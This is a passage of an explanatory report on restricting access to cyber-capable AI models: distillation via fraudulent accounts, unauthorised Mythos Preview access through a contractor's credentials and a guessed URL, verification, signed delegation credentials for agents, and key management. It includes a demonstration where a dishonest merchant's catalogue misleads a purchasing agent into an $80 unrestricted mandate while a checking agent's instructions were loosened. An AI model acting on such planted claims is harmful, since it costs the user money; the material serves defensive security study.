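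Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the laboratories went through commercial resellers. One reseller ran a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of other customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

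Accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so Anthropic had to find the campaigns by looking across accounts for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and near-identical prompts. It also traced some accounts to particular researchers through request metadata. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and uses the episode to argue for export controls, so its attribution deserves some caution, but it has less reason to exaggerate how many fraudulent accounts got past its own checks.

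Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 24,000 accounts had gone through a passport check, and most ordinary accounts don't need one, so the figure isn't evidence that thousands of people defeated such checks. But applicants evidently lie to gain trusted status as well as ordinary access. Anthropic says the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts were security research programmes, educational accounts and start-ups, and that it has tightened verification for all three.

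Tighter checks on those routes did not end large-scale distillation. Lawfare reports that in a later letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is an average of at most about 1,150 exchanges per account. The letter suggests that replacing banned accounts remained affordable, but it doesn't show that the new checks failed, because the operators may have used other routes.

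### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing, which made it harder to get in by lying. It announced the programme and the model, Claude Mythos Preview, together on 7 April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), 12 launch partners (counting Anthropic itself) and about 40 other organisations received access. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

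Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and it received screenshots and a live demonstration. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the method. One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used this person's credentials. The group drew on details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training start-up, to locate the model. The Next Web adds that the members guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models.

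The group reportedly kept using Mythos but avoided cybersecurity tasks so that nobody would notice. Bloomberg's source said the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no sign that the activity reached beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic did not confirm the borrowed credentials, the guessed address, the link to Mercor or the access to other models. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos, but the explanation of how the group got in comes mainly from one anonymous source.

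If that explanation is right, checking the contractor's identity more carefully would not have helped, because the contractor was a real business with a real reason to test Anthropic's models. Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach needed only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". A guessed address should be useless to anyone whose account lacks permission for the model at that address. Forgery took the group almost no effort, because it already included the contractor's employee.

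David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. A simple calculation supports this. If each person with access had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 86% with 2,000 people, 7% with the 75 that Red Team Access allows, and 2.5% with the 25 in Specialized Access. The last two percentages are for a single organisation, so the overall risk grows with every organisation a provider approves. Lindner also inferred that China must already have had the model. That is possible, but one group's success through an insider is weak evidence for it.

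### Who benefits and who is shut out

Without such programmes, a provider would have to give the restricted capability to everyone or to nobody. If nobody had it, defenders would lose a good deal. Mozilla used the Mythos preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders met high refusal rates across the leading models, a problem Campbell and colleagues also measured in older models. Verification lets a provider relax the safeguards for defenders without relaxing them for every anonymous user.

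But providers also refuse people wrongly. In the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports that Anthropic's programme accepted them at once, while OpenAI found them ineligible even though they had passed Persona's check. In another post, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user reports losing Blue access through a fault at OpenAI after holding it for more than a month. OpenAI told the user to apply again, then found them ineligible. OpenAI acknowledges that it mistakenly removed access from some individual accounts while correcting a technical issue. Two complaints don't establish how common wrongful refusals are, and OpenAI may have had undisclosed reasons for finding these users ineligible.

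OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a verification result or explain the checks behind it. This rule has a security purpose, since attackers could otherwise deceive or bribe staff into granting access, but it also leaves honest applicants with no useful way to object. Anthropic's stated policy is more forgiving. It lets rejected organisations and individuals apply again after seven days with stronger evidence, and it provides a help form for people whose identity check keeps failing.

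The privacy risks begin with the ID and selfie. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images, that Anthropic can view them when needed, such as to review an appeal, and that neither company may use them for marketing or to train Anthropic's models. These limits are reasonable, but they don't remove the risk of a breach. Stolen passport photographs and selfies of security researchers would help a thief impersonate people who hold valuable access, and the victims couldn't change their faces the way they could change a stolen password.

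Retaining data also exposes customers' work, because a tester's conversations may describe flaws that a client hasn't yet fixed. Anthropic normally requires retention for everyone in its programme so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations have an exemption for internal use. It is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring. Eligible customers would be able to keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, which customers must request separately.

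Small operators find it harder to qualify. A consultant who works alone can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue as an individual, but not the higher tiers. Registering a company helps only if the company has strong proof, such as a CVE credit, because the other route requires two certified testers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that by June Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. Lobbying favours organisations with contacts and spare staff. A published application process is fairer, though the providers still decide which security firms can use the best tools, and they make money from the firms they approve.

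Foreign researchers may be refused access even when their evidence is good. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. On 12 June 2026 the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, inside or outside the United States, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, found that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the older preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. Nobody doubted ENISA's identity. By August, Anthropic was widening access to Mythos 5 again, but foreign organisations that rely on such models now know that the US government can suddenly cut off their access.

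### Identity credentials that governments sign

A government can sign a digital identity credential, so a provider does not have to judge a photograph of a card. The EU's digital identity wallets and the mobile driving licences that some US states issue work this way. After checking who the holder is, the government signs a statement containing their name, date of birth and a public key from their phone. When the holder applies for access, the provider verifies the signature and checks that the phone holds the matching private key.

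Making a false credential of this kind requires the government's signing key or a false approval from the office that issues it. A better printer or a more convincing deepfake doesn't help an attacker forge the signature. But if the government relies on a remote selfie check before issuing the credential, the attacker can use a deepfake against that check instead.

Signed credentials can also protect privacy better than a photographed passport. A government can sign each fact so that the holder can reveal it separately. Someone could then prove they are over 18 without disclosing an address or handing over an image. A provider of exploits will probably still want a name, because anonymity would make misuse harder to punish.

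Anthropic currently refuses digital and mobile IDs, including mobile driving licences. This makes sense for a check done by camera, because a licence on a phone screen is only a picture, which is easy to fake. To verify the government's signature on a mobile licence, Anthropic would have to receive the signed data and maintain a list of government keys that it accepts as trust anchors. Many passports already contain a chip with data signed by the issuing state, so reading the chip would extend some of the same protection to people without a digital wallet.

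Requiring a different government-signed identity for every account would mainly help against Sybil identities, where one person or group poses as many users. A reseller with 20,000 accounts would have to recruit 20,000 real people, which would cost $1 million at a hypothetical price of $50 each. The requirement would do little to stop a criminal who needs only one account and can hire one person. A state can also issue its own officers genuine credentials in false names.

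Researchers whose governments issue no suitable credential would still need another way to apply. If the provider keeps accepting photographed documents from them, forgers will claim to come from those countries too. Stricter checks on these applications would reduce the problem, but they would further burden the foreign researchers who already have the most trouble getting access.

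## Signed credentials that state and limit what is allowed

Approving a testing firm doesn't show that the owner of a particular server has agreed to an attack. A signed credential can give the provider a record of the owner's consent that software can check at every request.

### What a verifier checks

A signature makes a credential hard to alter, but much of the protection comes from the verifier comparing the credential's contents with the request. A careful verifier checks seven things.

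| Item | What the verifier confirms | What an attacker could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The signer has authority over the matter | Sign a permission for someone else's servers |
| Holder | The presenter controls the private key tied to the credential | Use a stolen copy |
| Scope | The action and target fall within the stated limits | Use permission for one server against another |
| Audience | The credential is meant for this verifier | Collect a credential at one service and present it at another |
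| Expiry | The current time falls within the valid period | Keep using an old permission |
| Nonce | This one-time number has not appeared before | Repeat a recorded request |
| Signature | The issuer signed exactly these bytes | Rewrite any part of the credential |

The verifier should check the signature before relying on any other field, since an attacker may have written all of them. It should also take the expected signature algorithm from its own settings rather than from the credential. Otherwise an attacker can submit a credential labelled as needing no signature, which has worked against real software.

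The provider has to check the issuer's authority over the servers as well as its key, because a client can put a valid signature on a permission to attack somebody else's servers. Public registries record which organisations hold which blocks of internet addresses, but a client that rents servers from a cloud company won't appear there. The provider could instead ask the client to publish a random code on each server, which is difficult for anyone who doesn't control the server.

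### What a thief can do with a copy

Most web services use bearer tokens. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) counts login cookies, API keys, unlisted links and OAuth tokens among them. OAuth is the common standard for letting an app act on someone's account. Bearer tokens are popular because they are simple and work in almost any software. But anyone who finds a copy in a log file can use it until the token expires or someone cancels it.

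Mutual TLS ties a token to the client's certificate. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and normally only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. The token contains a hash of that certificate, so the service can check that the token matches the certificate the client presented. A thief who has only the token can't open a connection with that certificate because they don't have the private key.

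DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) works one request at a time. The client signs a small message containing the type of request, the web address it goes to, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The token contains a hash of the client's public key, which lets the service check that the right client signed the message. A stolen token is useless alone, but a thief who also captures the signed message can repeat the request for a short time, unless the service rejects unique numbers it has already seen. DPoP also leaves the body of the request unsigned, so the thief could send different contents to the same address. In an exploit request, the target would normally be in the body, so the thief could change it.

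Neither method helps once the thief controls the holder's computer, because malware there can use the key to sign new requests even if it can't copy the key.

### A grant for one security test

In the running case, the client and the testing firm could both sign the following grant. (The addresses come from a block reserved for examples.)

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Issuers | The client, as owner of the servers; the firm, as operator of the agent |
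| Holder | The public key of the firm's agent |
| Audience | The model provider; the gateway that carries the agent's traffic |
| Targets | 203.0.113.16 to 203.0.113.31 |
| Techniques | Scanning; exploiting flaws in web applications |
| Valid | 09:00 UTC on 7 December 2026 to 09:00 UTC on 10 December 2026 (72 hours) |
| Delegation | To one further level of agents, with equal or narrower limits |

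The client signs to give consent as the owner. If only the firm signed, it would be giving itself permission to attack. The firm signs to confirm that the key belongs to its agent and that it is responsible for what the agent does. Without the firm's signature, someone could trick the client into entering the wrong key and obtain a grant that the firm knew nothing about.

At 14:00 on 8 December, the agent wants an exploit for a flaw it has found on 203.0.113.20. It asks the provider for a nonce. It then signs a request containing the nonce, a hash of the grant, the provider's name, the technique, the target and a description of the flaw. The provider's name is there to stop a dishonest service from passing the provider's nonce to the agent and forwarding the agent's answer. The provider now takes these steps:

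1. It finds the client's and the firm's public keys among those it accepts, and verifies both signatures on the grant.
2. It checks that nobody has revoked the grant or either key.
3. It finds its own name in the audience field and reads its own clock, which shows that 29 of the 72 hours have passed.
4. It verifies the agent's signature on the request, using the public key in the grant.
5. It confirms that it issued this nonce and that no earlier request used it, then marks it as used.
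6. It compares the technique and the target with the lists in the grant.

If any check fails, the provider refuses. Different checks stop different attempts to get around the grant.

| Attempt | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| A thief resends the agent's request | The provider has already marked the nonce as used |
| The thief puts a fresh nonce into the old request | The agent's signature no longer matches |
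| The thief changes the target in a captured request | The agent's signature no longer matches |
| The agent itself signs a request for 203.0.113.40 | The signature is valid, but the address lies outside the range |
| Someone widens the range in the grant | The client's and the firm's signatures no longer match |
| The agent sends a new request at 09:05 on 10 December | The grant expired five minutes earlier |

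The attempt with a fresh nonce shows why the nonce has to be inside the signed message. Otherwise, an attacker could attach a new nonce to an old proof. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández make signing the nonce a precondition of replay protection in their formal model. The provider also has to remember used nonces, but only while requests containing them could still pass the time check.

### Passing on part of a permission

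A testing agent that splits its work among several sub-agents can delegate a narrower permission to each. If it shared its private key with them instead, every sub-agent would have the full permission and the provider couldn't tell them apart.

Birgisson and colleagues designed the macaroon, a credential whose holder can further restrict what it allows without contacting the issuer. It relies on HMAC, a keyed hash that turns a key *k* and a message *m* into a short tag, written HMAC(*k*, *m*). Nobody can compute the tag without *k*, and the tag doesn't reveal *k*.

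Suppose the provider issues the firm a macaroon for exploit requests. It picks a secret key *K* and an identifier *id*, and computes the tag

*t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

The firm receives *id* and *t*₀. Before passing the macaroon to its agent, the firm adds the restriction *r*₁, "target between 203.0.113.16 and 203.0.113.31", using the old tag as the key for the new one:

*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, *r*₁)

The agent gets *id*, *r*₁ and *t*₁, but not *t*₀. It adds *r*₂, "target is 203.0.113.20", for a sub-agent:

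*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, *r*₂)

The sub-agent presents *id*, *r*₁, *r*₂ and *t*₂. The provider has *K*, so it can recompute the whole sequence and compare the result with *t*₂. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction. To remove *r*₂, the sub-agent would need *t*₁, and computing *t*₁ from *t*₂ means recovering an HMAC key from its output. The sub-agent can add a restriction reading "any target", but *r*₁ and *r*₂ still have to hold.

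A restriction can also require evidence from a third party. For example, the provider might require the client to confirm that the test is still going ahead. The provider creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies in the macaroon, one for the client's server and one for itself. The agent sends the first copy to the client's server, which checks the condition and uses the key to make a second macaroon, valid for perhaps five minutes. The provider recovers the key from its own copy and uses it to verify the second macaroon. This lets the client take part in the decision without contacting the provider during the test.

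Macaroons have two main drawbacks here. They are bearer tokens unless one of their restrictions names the holder's key, a field that Madden (2024) lists among the OAuth fields a macaroon can include. Verifying a macaroon also requires *K*, and anyone who knows *K* can forge one, so the provider could not let the client's gateway check its macaroons without also letting the gateway create them. Madden adds that macaroons have no formal standard.

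Public-key chains avoid the shared secret, because a verifier needs only public keys and can check a chain without being able to forge one. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes such a chain for AI agents, built on an existing token format called Biscuit. The person or system that starts the chain signs a block that sets the initial permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates then adds a block, signed with its own key, that names the recipient, narrows the permissions and describes the purpose.

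The scheme adds little overhead. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and verifying a chain of five takes less than a millisecond. In a test with several agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash, the scheme added 2.35 milliseconds, under 0.1% of the total time. Prakash made 600 attack attempts in six categories, and the software rejected all of them. This is good evidence that the reference implementation performs its intended checks, but weaker evidence that it would stop attacks its designer didn't think of.

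In OAuth token exchange, a central authorisation server handles delegation. An agent sends its token to the server and asks for a narrower one that a sub-agent can use at a particular service. The new token can list the current actor and earlier ones in an optional field, so Prakash's objection that it has no record of the original chain is too strong. But the server writes this record, and the delegators don't each sign it.

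| | Macaroon | Public-key chain | OAuth token exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow it | Any holder, offline | Any holder the chain allows, offline | The authorisation server |
| Who can verify it | A service with the secret key | Anyone with the right public keys | Services that trust the server |
| What an attacker must steal to create wider permissions | The secret key | The first issuer's private key | The server's signing key |
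| Evidence of who delegated | None by default | Each delegator's signature | The server's record |

Within one company, token exchange is often the sensible choice, as Prakash accepts, because the software is mature and the server can refuse individual delegations. A test that involves a client, a testing firm and a model provider has no server that all three naturally trust, so a public-key chain suits it better.

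### What remains after several delegations

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines an agent's effective authority as the overlap of all the unexpired permissions along its chain. If *S*₁ to *S*ₙ are the scopes, then

effective authority = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ

Suppose the testing agent gives a sub-agent permission to scan addresses 203.0.113.24 to 203.0.113.40 until 12 December. The original grant covers addresses only up to 203.0.113.31 and expires at 09:00 on 10 December, so the sub-agent may scan only addresses 24 to 31, and only until then. It may not exploit anything, because the testing agent did not include that permission.

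*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a design for signed permissions that a proxy checks at every tool call, would reject this whole chain because the sub-agent's permission goes beyond its parent's. Racioppi was still building it and had no test results to report. Neither rule gives the sub-agent extra authority. Rejection interrupts the work but exposes the mistake, which seems preferable when the work is attacking servers. Racioppi's rule also covers human approval: if the original permission requires a person to confirm an action, an agent can't delegate the right to do it unattended.

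To enforce a limit on a total, the verifier has to keep a shared count, because checking overlap isn't enough. If a grant allows 20 exploit requests and the agent passes the full allowance to each of five sub-agents, all five chains are valid, and together the sub-agents can make 100 requests. The verifier must also reserve each request before it is carried out, or two sub-agents asking at the same moment could both get the last one. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, proposes such reservations for payments. Racioppi lists the interaction between quotas and delegation as an open design problem.

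### Credentials designed for AI agents

Many tool servers have had much weaker protection than any of these designs. Prakash cites a scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to call tools. None of them had authentication. The protocol has since added optional support for OAuth, which is widely deployed elsewhere. More ambitious schemes for agents are mostly at the research stage.

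An ordinary certificate stays valid even when the agent changes. An agent that had permission to write and test code might later install a web browser, and its certificate would still pass every check. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026; not the Zhou who co-wrote the access-control survey) addresses this problem with a certificate that names the agent's model and contains a hash of the agent's tool list. The list gives each tool's name, version and permissions, along with a hash of its source code. Before granting access, the verifier hashes the current list and compares the result with the hash in the certificate. Adding or altering a tool changes the hash, so the agent loses access until someone issues a new certificate.

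Zhou's prototype verifies a certificate in 97 microseconds. A version that lets the agent hide parts of its tool list takes 13.8 milliseconds. In a test with Claude models, the system detected all seven staged attacks, including a swapped tool and an undeclared model, and raised no false alarms in 630 legitimate tool calls. Zhou chose attacks that the system's checks cover, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect others.

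The tool hash has significant gaps. For a closed-source tool, it covers only the public description, so the vendor can change the code without changing the hash. It also reveals little about what an agent can do with a tool that runs arbitrary commands, which a testing agent is likely to need. A compromised agent could also report its old tool list, unless something it doesn't control, such as a proxy or attested hardware, checks which tools it can actually use.

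Naming a model in a credential does not prove that the agent ran it. Where no hardware can attest to this, Zhou suggests repeating some requests on the declared model and comparing the answers character by character. With random sampling switched off, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 out of 1 for agreement with its own earlier answers, but Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.169. Different models compared with each other averaged 0.114, so the method could barely distinguish Kimi K2.5 from a substitute. Even a model that passes 50 such checks could differ on up to about 9% of requests, at 99% confidence, so a substitute that misbehaves only rarely could go undetected.

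A testing firm might have to show that its contract allows a request without showing the provider the contract. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández address this kind of problem with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The agent sends its identifier, a hash of its plan, a nonce and the time. It does not reveal its secret key, the plan or its private attributes, such as the terms of the contract. The proof is meant to establish that the identifier comes from the agent's secret key, that the hash comes from the plan, and that the plan and attributes satisfy the policy. The proof fails if it is attached to a different agent, plan or nonce.

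The prototype takes about 352 milliseconds to produce an 805-byte proof and 309 to verify it. These times include starting the software, so a service that stays running should be faster. The prototype expresses the statement being proved as 531 arithmetic constraints. A single SHA-256 hash normally needs more than 20,000, so the prototype probably computes the plan's hash outside the proof. If so, the proof refers to a hash but does not establish that the hashed plan satisfies the policy.

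The prototype also doesn't tie a proof to a particular version of the policy, and anyone who kept the secret values from its initial setup could forge proofs. Even a flawless version wouldn't show that the policy was right. The privacy gain may be small for exploit requests, because the model needs a lot of information about the target to write a working exploit.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is closer to practical use. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 0.2, which Google released in April and which lets an agent buy things while the user is away. The user first approves an "open mandate", which is signed with either the user's own credential or a key belonging to the company behind the agent. It sets limits, such as a maximum price, and contains the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable product, the merchant signs the final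 items and price. The agent then signs two "closed mandates", one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed offer and a link to the open mandate. The merchant and the payment services check the signatures, links and limits, and should accept each closed mandate only once. A thief can't move the payment to another purchase, because the hash would not match.

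Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own. They assumed that nobody could forge a signature or swap one mandate for another, but still identified 48 threats and rated eight of them high.

### Valid grants that permit the wrong thing

In one of their demonstrations, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for at most $50. A dishonest merchant claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent turns this into an open mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who gets the money. A second agent should object but doesn't, because someone has loosened its instructions. The user sees the $80 ceiling, accepts the explanation and approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the $50 camera, and every signature is valid.

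Leaving out the payee is the more dangerous mistake, because AP2 treats a missing restriction as permission to pay anyone. *Mandato* blocks any tool that a permission doesn't list, but as Racioppi defines it, a listed payment tool with no payee limit could also pay anyone. A safer format would require the issuer to fill in every sensitive field, even if only with the word "any". Aviv and colleagues similarly suggest that the approval screen should point out a missing payee restriction and reject the mandate unless the user explicitly accepts it.

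The testing grant could go wrong in similar ways. One of the 16 addresses might be a shared server that also hosts other companies' websites. The client might give up a rented cloud server on the second day, and the cloud company might assign its address to another customer before the 72 hours end. "Exploiting flaws in web applications" also doesn't specify whether the agent may continue from a web server to the database behind it. Having a model write the scope doesn't remove the problem. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that choose permissions by matching them to a description of the task. Cryptography can then stop later agents from widening those permissions, but it can't detect whether they were too wide from the start.

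A signer may also approve something other than what the screen shows. In an example from Blackburn and colleagues, two managers approve a batch of payments on a screen, but the file their company then sends to the bank doesn't match what they saw. Blackburn and colleagues propose tying the approval to a hash of the exact transaction, so that any later change invalidates it. This protects the transaction after approval, but people can't tell from a hash what they are approving, so they still depend on the screen to display the right transaction. Aviv and colleagues therefore want the software that displays an AP2 mandate to sign only the bytes it has displayed. Even this would not have protected the camera buyer, who saw the real ceiling but believed a false reason for it.

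Purpose is even harder to express in a form that software can check. Prakash's delegation blocks and Racioppi's mandates both include a written purpose, which may help an investigator later. But a dishonest agent or employee can write whatever purpose the reader expects. Racioppi says explicitly that *Mandato* is not meant to prevent misuse that satisfies every stated condition.

This limitation is especially serious for exploits. Suppose an employee of the testing firm wants to break into another company that runs the same web software as the client. The employee has the agent request an exploit for 203.0.113.20 on the second day of the test. The agent's key, the target, the technique and the time all match the grant, so the provider delivers the exploit. The address range in the grant limits only which requests the provider accepts, so the employee can then use the exploit against the other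 company.

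## Keeping, replacing and revoking keys

The provider's six checks on a grant assume that nobody else can use the client's or the testing firm's private key. A dishonest employee of the firm who obtains the client's signing key can forge the client's consent to anything, and the forged grant will pass the checks. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft guide from NIST, the US standards institute, describes how US agencies and cloud companies should guard such keys. It covers signed login and access tokens, but most of its advice applies equally to signed permissions. Galluzzo told Fierce Network, in *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, that a stolen signing key makes attacks much harder to detect because the forged tokens look legitimate.

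An attacker can strike at any stage of a key's life.

| Stage | What should happen | Typical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A device picks a random private key | Guess the output of a faulty random-number generator |
| Storage | The key stays inside protected hardware | Copy it from a server or a backup |
| Use | The hardware signs what approved software sends it | Take over the software and ask for signatures |
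| Rotation | A new key replaces the old one on schedule | Use an old key that nobody retired |
| Revocation | Verifiers stop accepting a stolen key | Act before anyone notices the theft |
| Recovery | The owner replaces a lost key | Pose as an owner who has lost a key |

### Creating and storing a key

A private key starts as a random number. If the generator is faulty, an attacker may be able to reproduce the key without access to the owner's computer. Between 2006 and 2008, a bug in the Debian version of Linux limited its key generator to 32,768 possible starting points, few enough for an attacker to try them all. Galluzzo and Regenscheid therefore require organisations to generate keys inside cryptographic modules that have passed US government validation. They also recommend keeping an inventory of keys so that organisations don't forget any they need to retire.

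Large services often copy one signing key to several servers so they can keep running if a server fails. Each copy gives an attacker another opportunity to steal the key. If an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing the key from any one server in a given year, independently of the others, keeping it on three servers raises the chance of theft that year to 14%.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates a key and uses it internally. A program sends the HSM a hash and gets back a signature without seeing the key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require HSMs for systems whose failure would do the most damage. For moderate-risk systems, they also accept a security chip in the server or a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of its machine. They allow software storage only for low-risk systems. A key that can authorise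 working exploits seems to belong in an HSM.

### Hardware that signs for an intruder

An HSM can't determine why a program is requesting a signature. Suppose an intruder takes over the server that sends the client's grants to its HSM. The intruder can't copy the key, but can submit grants that name the intruder's own agent, and the HSM will sign them. At 100 signatures a second, the intruder can obtain 60,000 grants in ten minutes. Once the client has cleaned up the server, the intruder can't obtain any more, but the existing grants keep working until they expire or someone revokes them.

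Hardware storage still helps because the intruder has to stay connected to get signatures, which gives the client a chance to notice. The client can also use a small, separate program to check requests before they reach the HSM and refuse any grant that lasts longer than 72 hours or covers addresses outside the client's network. The provider can set its own maximum duration and reject longer grants even when the signatures are valid.

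Passkeys give individual users similar protection. The user's device creates a separate key pair for each website and gives the site the public key. At login, the device proves possession of the private key by signing the site's address and a random number from the site. A fake login page can forward the number, but it can't get a signature that names the real site.

Many passkeys sync through a cloud account, which helps people who lose a phone but also exposes the passkeys if an attacker takes over that account. A hardware-backed passkey stays in one physical device, such as a USB key. The FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* explains that nobody can copy or extract such a key remotely. (The alliance is the industry body behind passkeys.)

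OpenAI tightened its login rules for approved security researchers twice in 2026. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that from 1 June, individuals using the company's most capable and permissive cyber models would have to log in with a passkey or physical security key and could no longer use a password. Passkeys stored in software qualified. Organisations could instead declare that their own login systems resist phishing. Biometric Update reports that since 1 September individual members have needed a hardware-backed passkey, and that those without one drop back to standard model access. Yubico (2026), which sells hardware keys, confirmed that the requirement took effect that day.

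A passkey protects the login, but not necessarily the session that follows. After login, most sites give the browser a session token so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. This is usually a bearer token, which malware on the user's computer can copy. OpenAI shortens sessions on protected accounts for this reason. An attacker who hijacks a session may also be able to add their own passkey, unless the site asks for an existing one first.

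### Stolen sessions on the open market

Criminals collect session tokens in bulk with infostealers, malware that copies passwords, tokens and files from infected computers. In August 2026, Okta examined a batch of stolen data that a criminal vendor had released free on Telegram to attract subscribers. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries.

| Provider | Login tokens found | Unexpired on 2 August |
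|---|---|---|
| Google, all services | 9,829 | 9,213 |
| Microsoft, all services | 2,491 | 1,763 |
| Amazon, all services | 349 | 254 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 |
| Gamma, Notion, Character.ai, Cursor, Poe and Pika combined | 368 | 299 |

Okta also found 1,843 unexpired tokens in two other formats, one used mainly by OpenAI, and 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter.

Okta's conclusion that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens is true only if every Google login counts as AI-related, because a single Google token covers email and other services as well as Gemini. Anthropic tokens were on 404 machines, or 7% of the total. Even an unexpired token may not work, because the provider may have cancelled it or may accept connections only from certain addresses. But the data came from one free sample, so the total number of stolen AI sessions on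 sale must be far larger.

Device-Bound Session Credentials, a newer web technology, use a private key on the user's device to apply proof of possession to browser sessions. Recent versions of Chrome for Windows support them, but websites must add support too, and Okta says adoption is at an early stage.

### How long a stolen credential lasts

Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen credential even when nobody notices the theft. A credential stolen at a random moment has half its lifetime left on average, so a thief can use a seven-day key for an average of 3.5 days and a one-hour token for 30 minutes. If the owner discovers every theft and revokes the key exactly one day after it was stolen, the average for the seven-day key falls to about 22 hours, but the one-hour token expires long before the owner can revoke it.

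In the earlier example, a criminal spent $4,000 to get a working stolen credential and earned $1,000 a day from it. With only 3.5 days of use, the criminal would earn $3,500 at a total cost of $5,350, including running costs and the expected penalty. A one-hour token would bring in almost nothing at that rate. But 30 minutes is plenty of time to request one valuable exploit, and a thief with lasting access to the computer can steal each new token as it arrives.

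Anthropic has begun to phase out long-lived keys in its programme for verified security users. In Defense Access, the lowest tier, the console currently allows only API keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, the tier will allow no static API keys and will require login methods that resist phishing. Customers in the two higher tiers already have to turn off API keys in the console.

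Anthropic recommends workload identity federation as the replacement. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes how a program can prove its identity through a service the customer already uses, such as a cloud platform:

1. The customer tells Anthropic which identity service to trust and which programs may have access.
2. The program gets a signed identity token from that service.
3. Anthropic verifies the signature and compares the token with the customer's rules.
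4. Anthropic returns a short-lived access token, which the software renews automatically.

The testing firm no longer has to store an Anthropic key that someone could steal. However, Anthropic's *Authentication* describes the access token as a short-lived bearer token, so anyone who steals it can use it while it is valid. Anthropic also warns that a long-lived secret elsewhere can undermine the arrangement. Suppose a developer's laptop holds a cloud key that lasts a year and can create identity tokens. A thief who steals the key at a random point in that year can keep getting new access tokens for six months on average.

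### A signing key that outlived its retirement date

Replacing a signing key takes more coordination than replacing a token, because every verifier needs the new public key first. The issuer publishes it, waits for verifiers to load it, and then starts signing with the new private key. The old public key must stay available until the last credentials signed with the old private key expire. The issuer then withdraws that public key and destroys every copy of the old private key, including backups.

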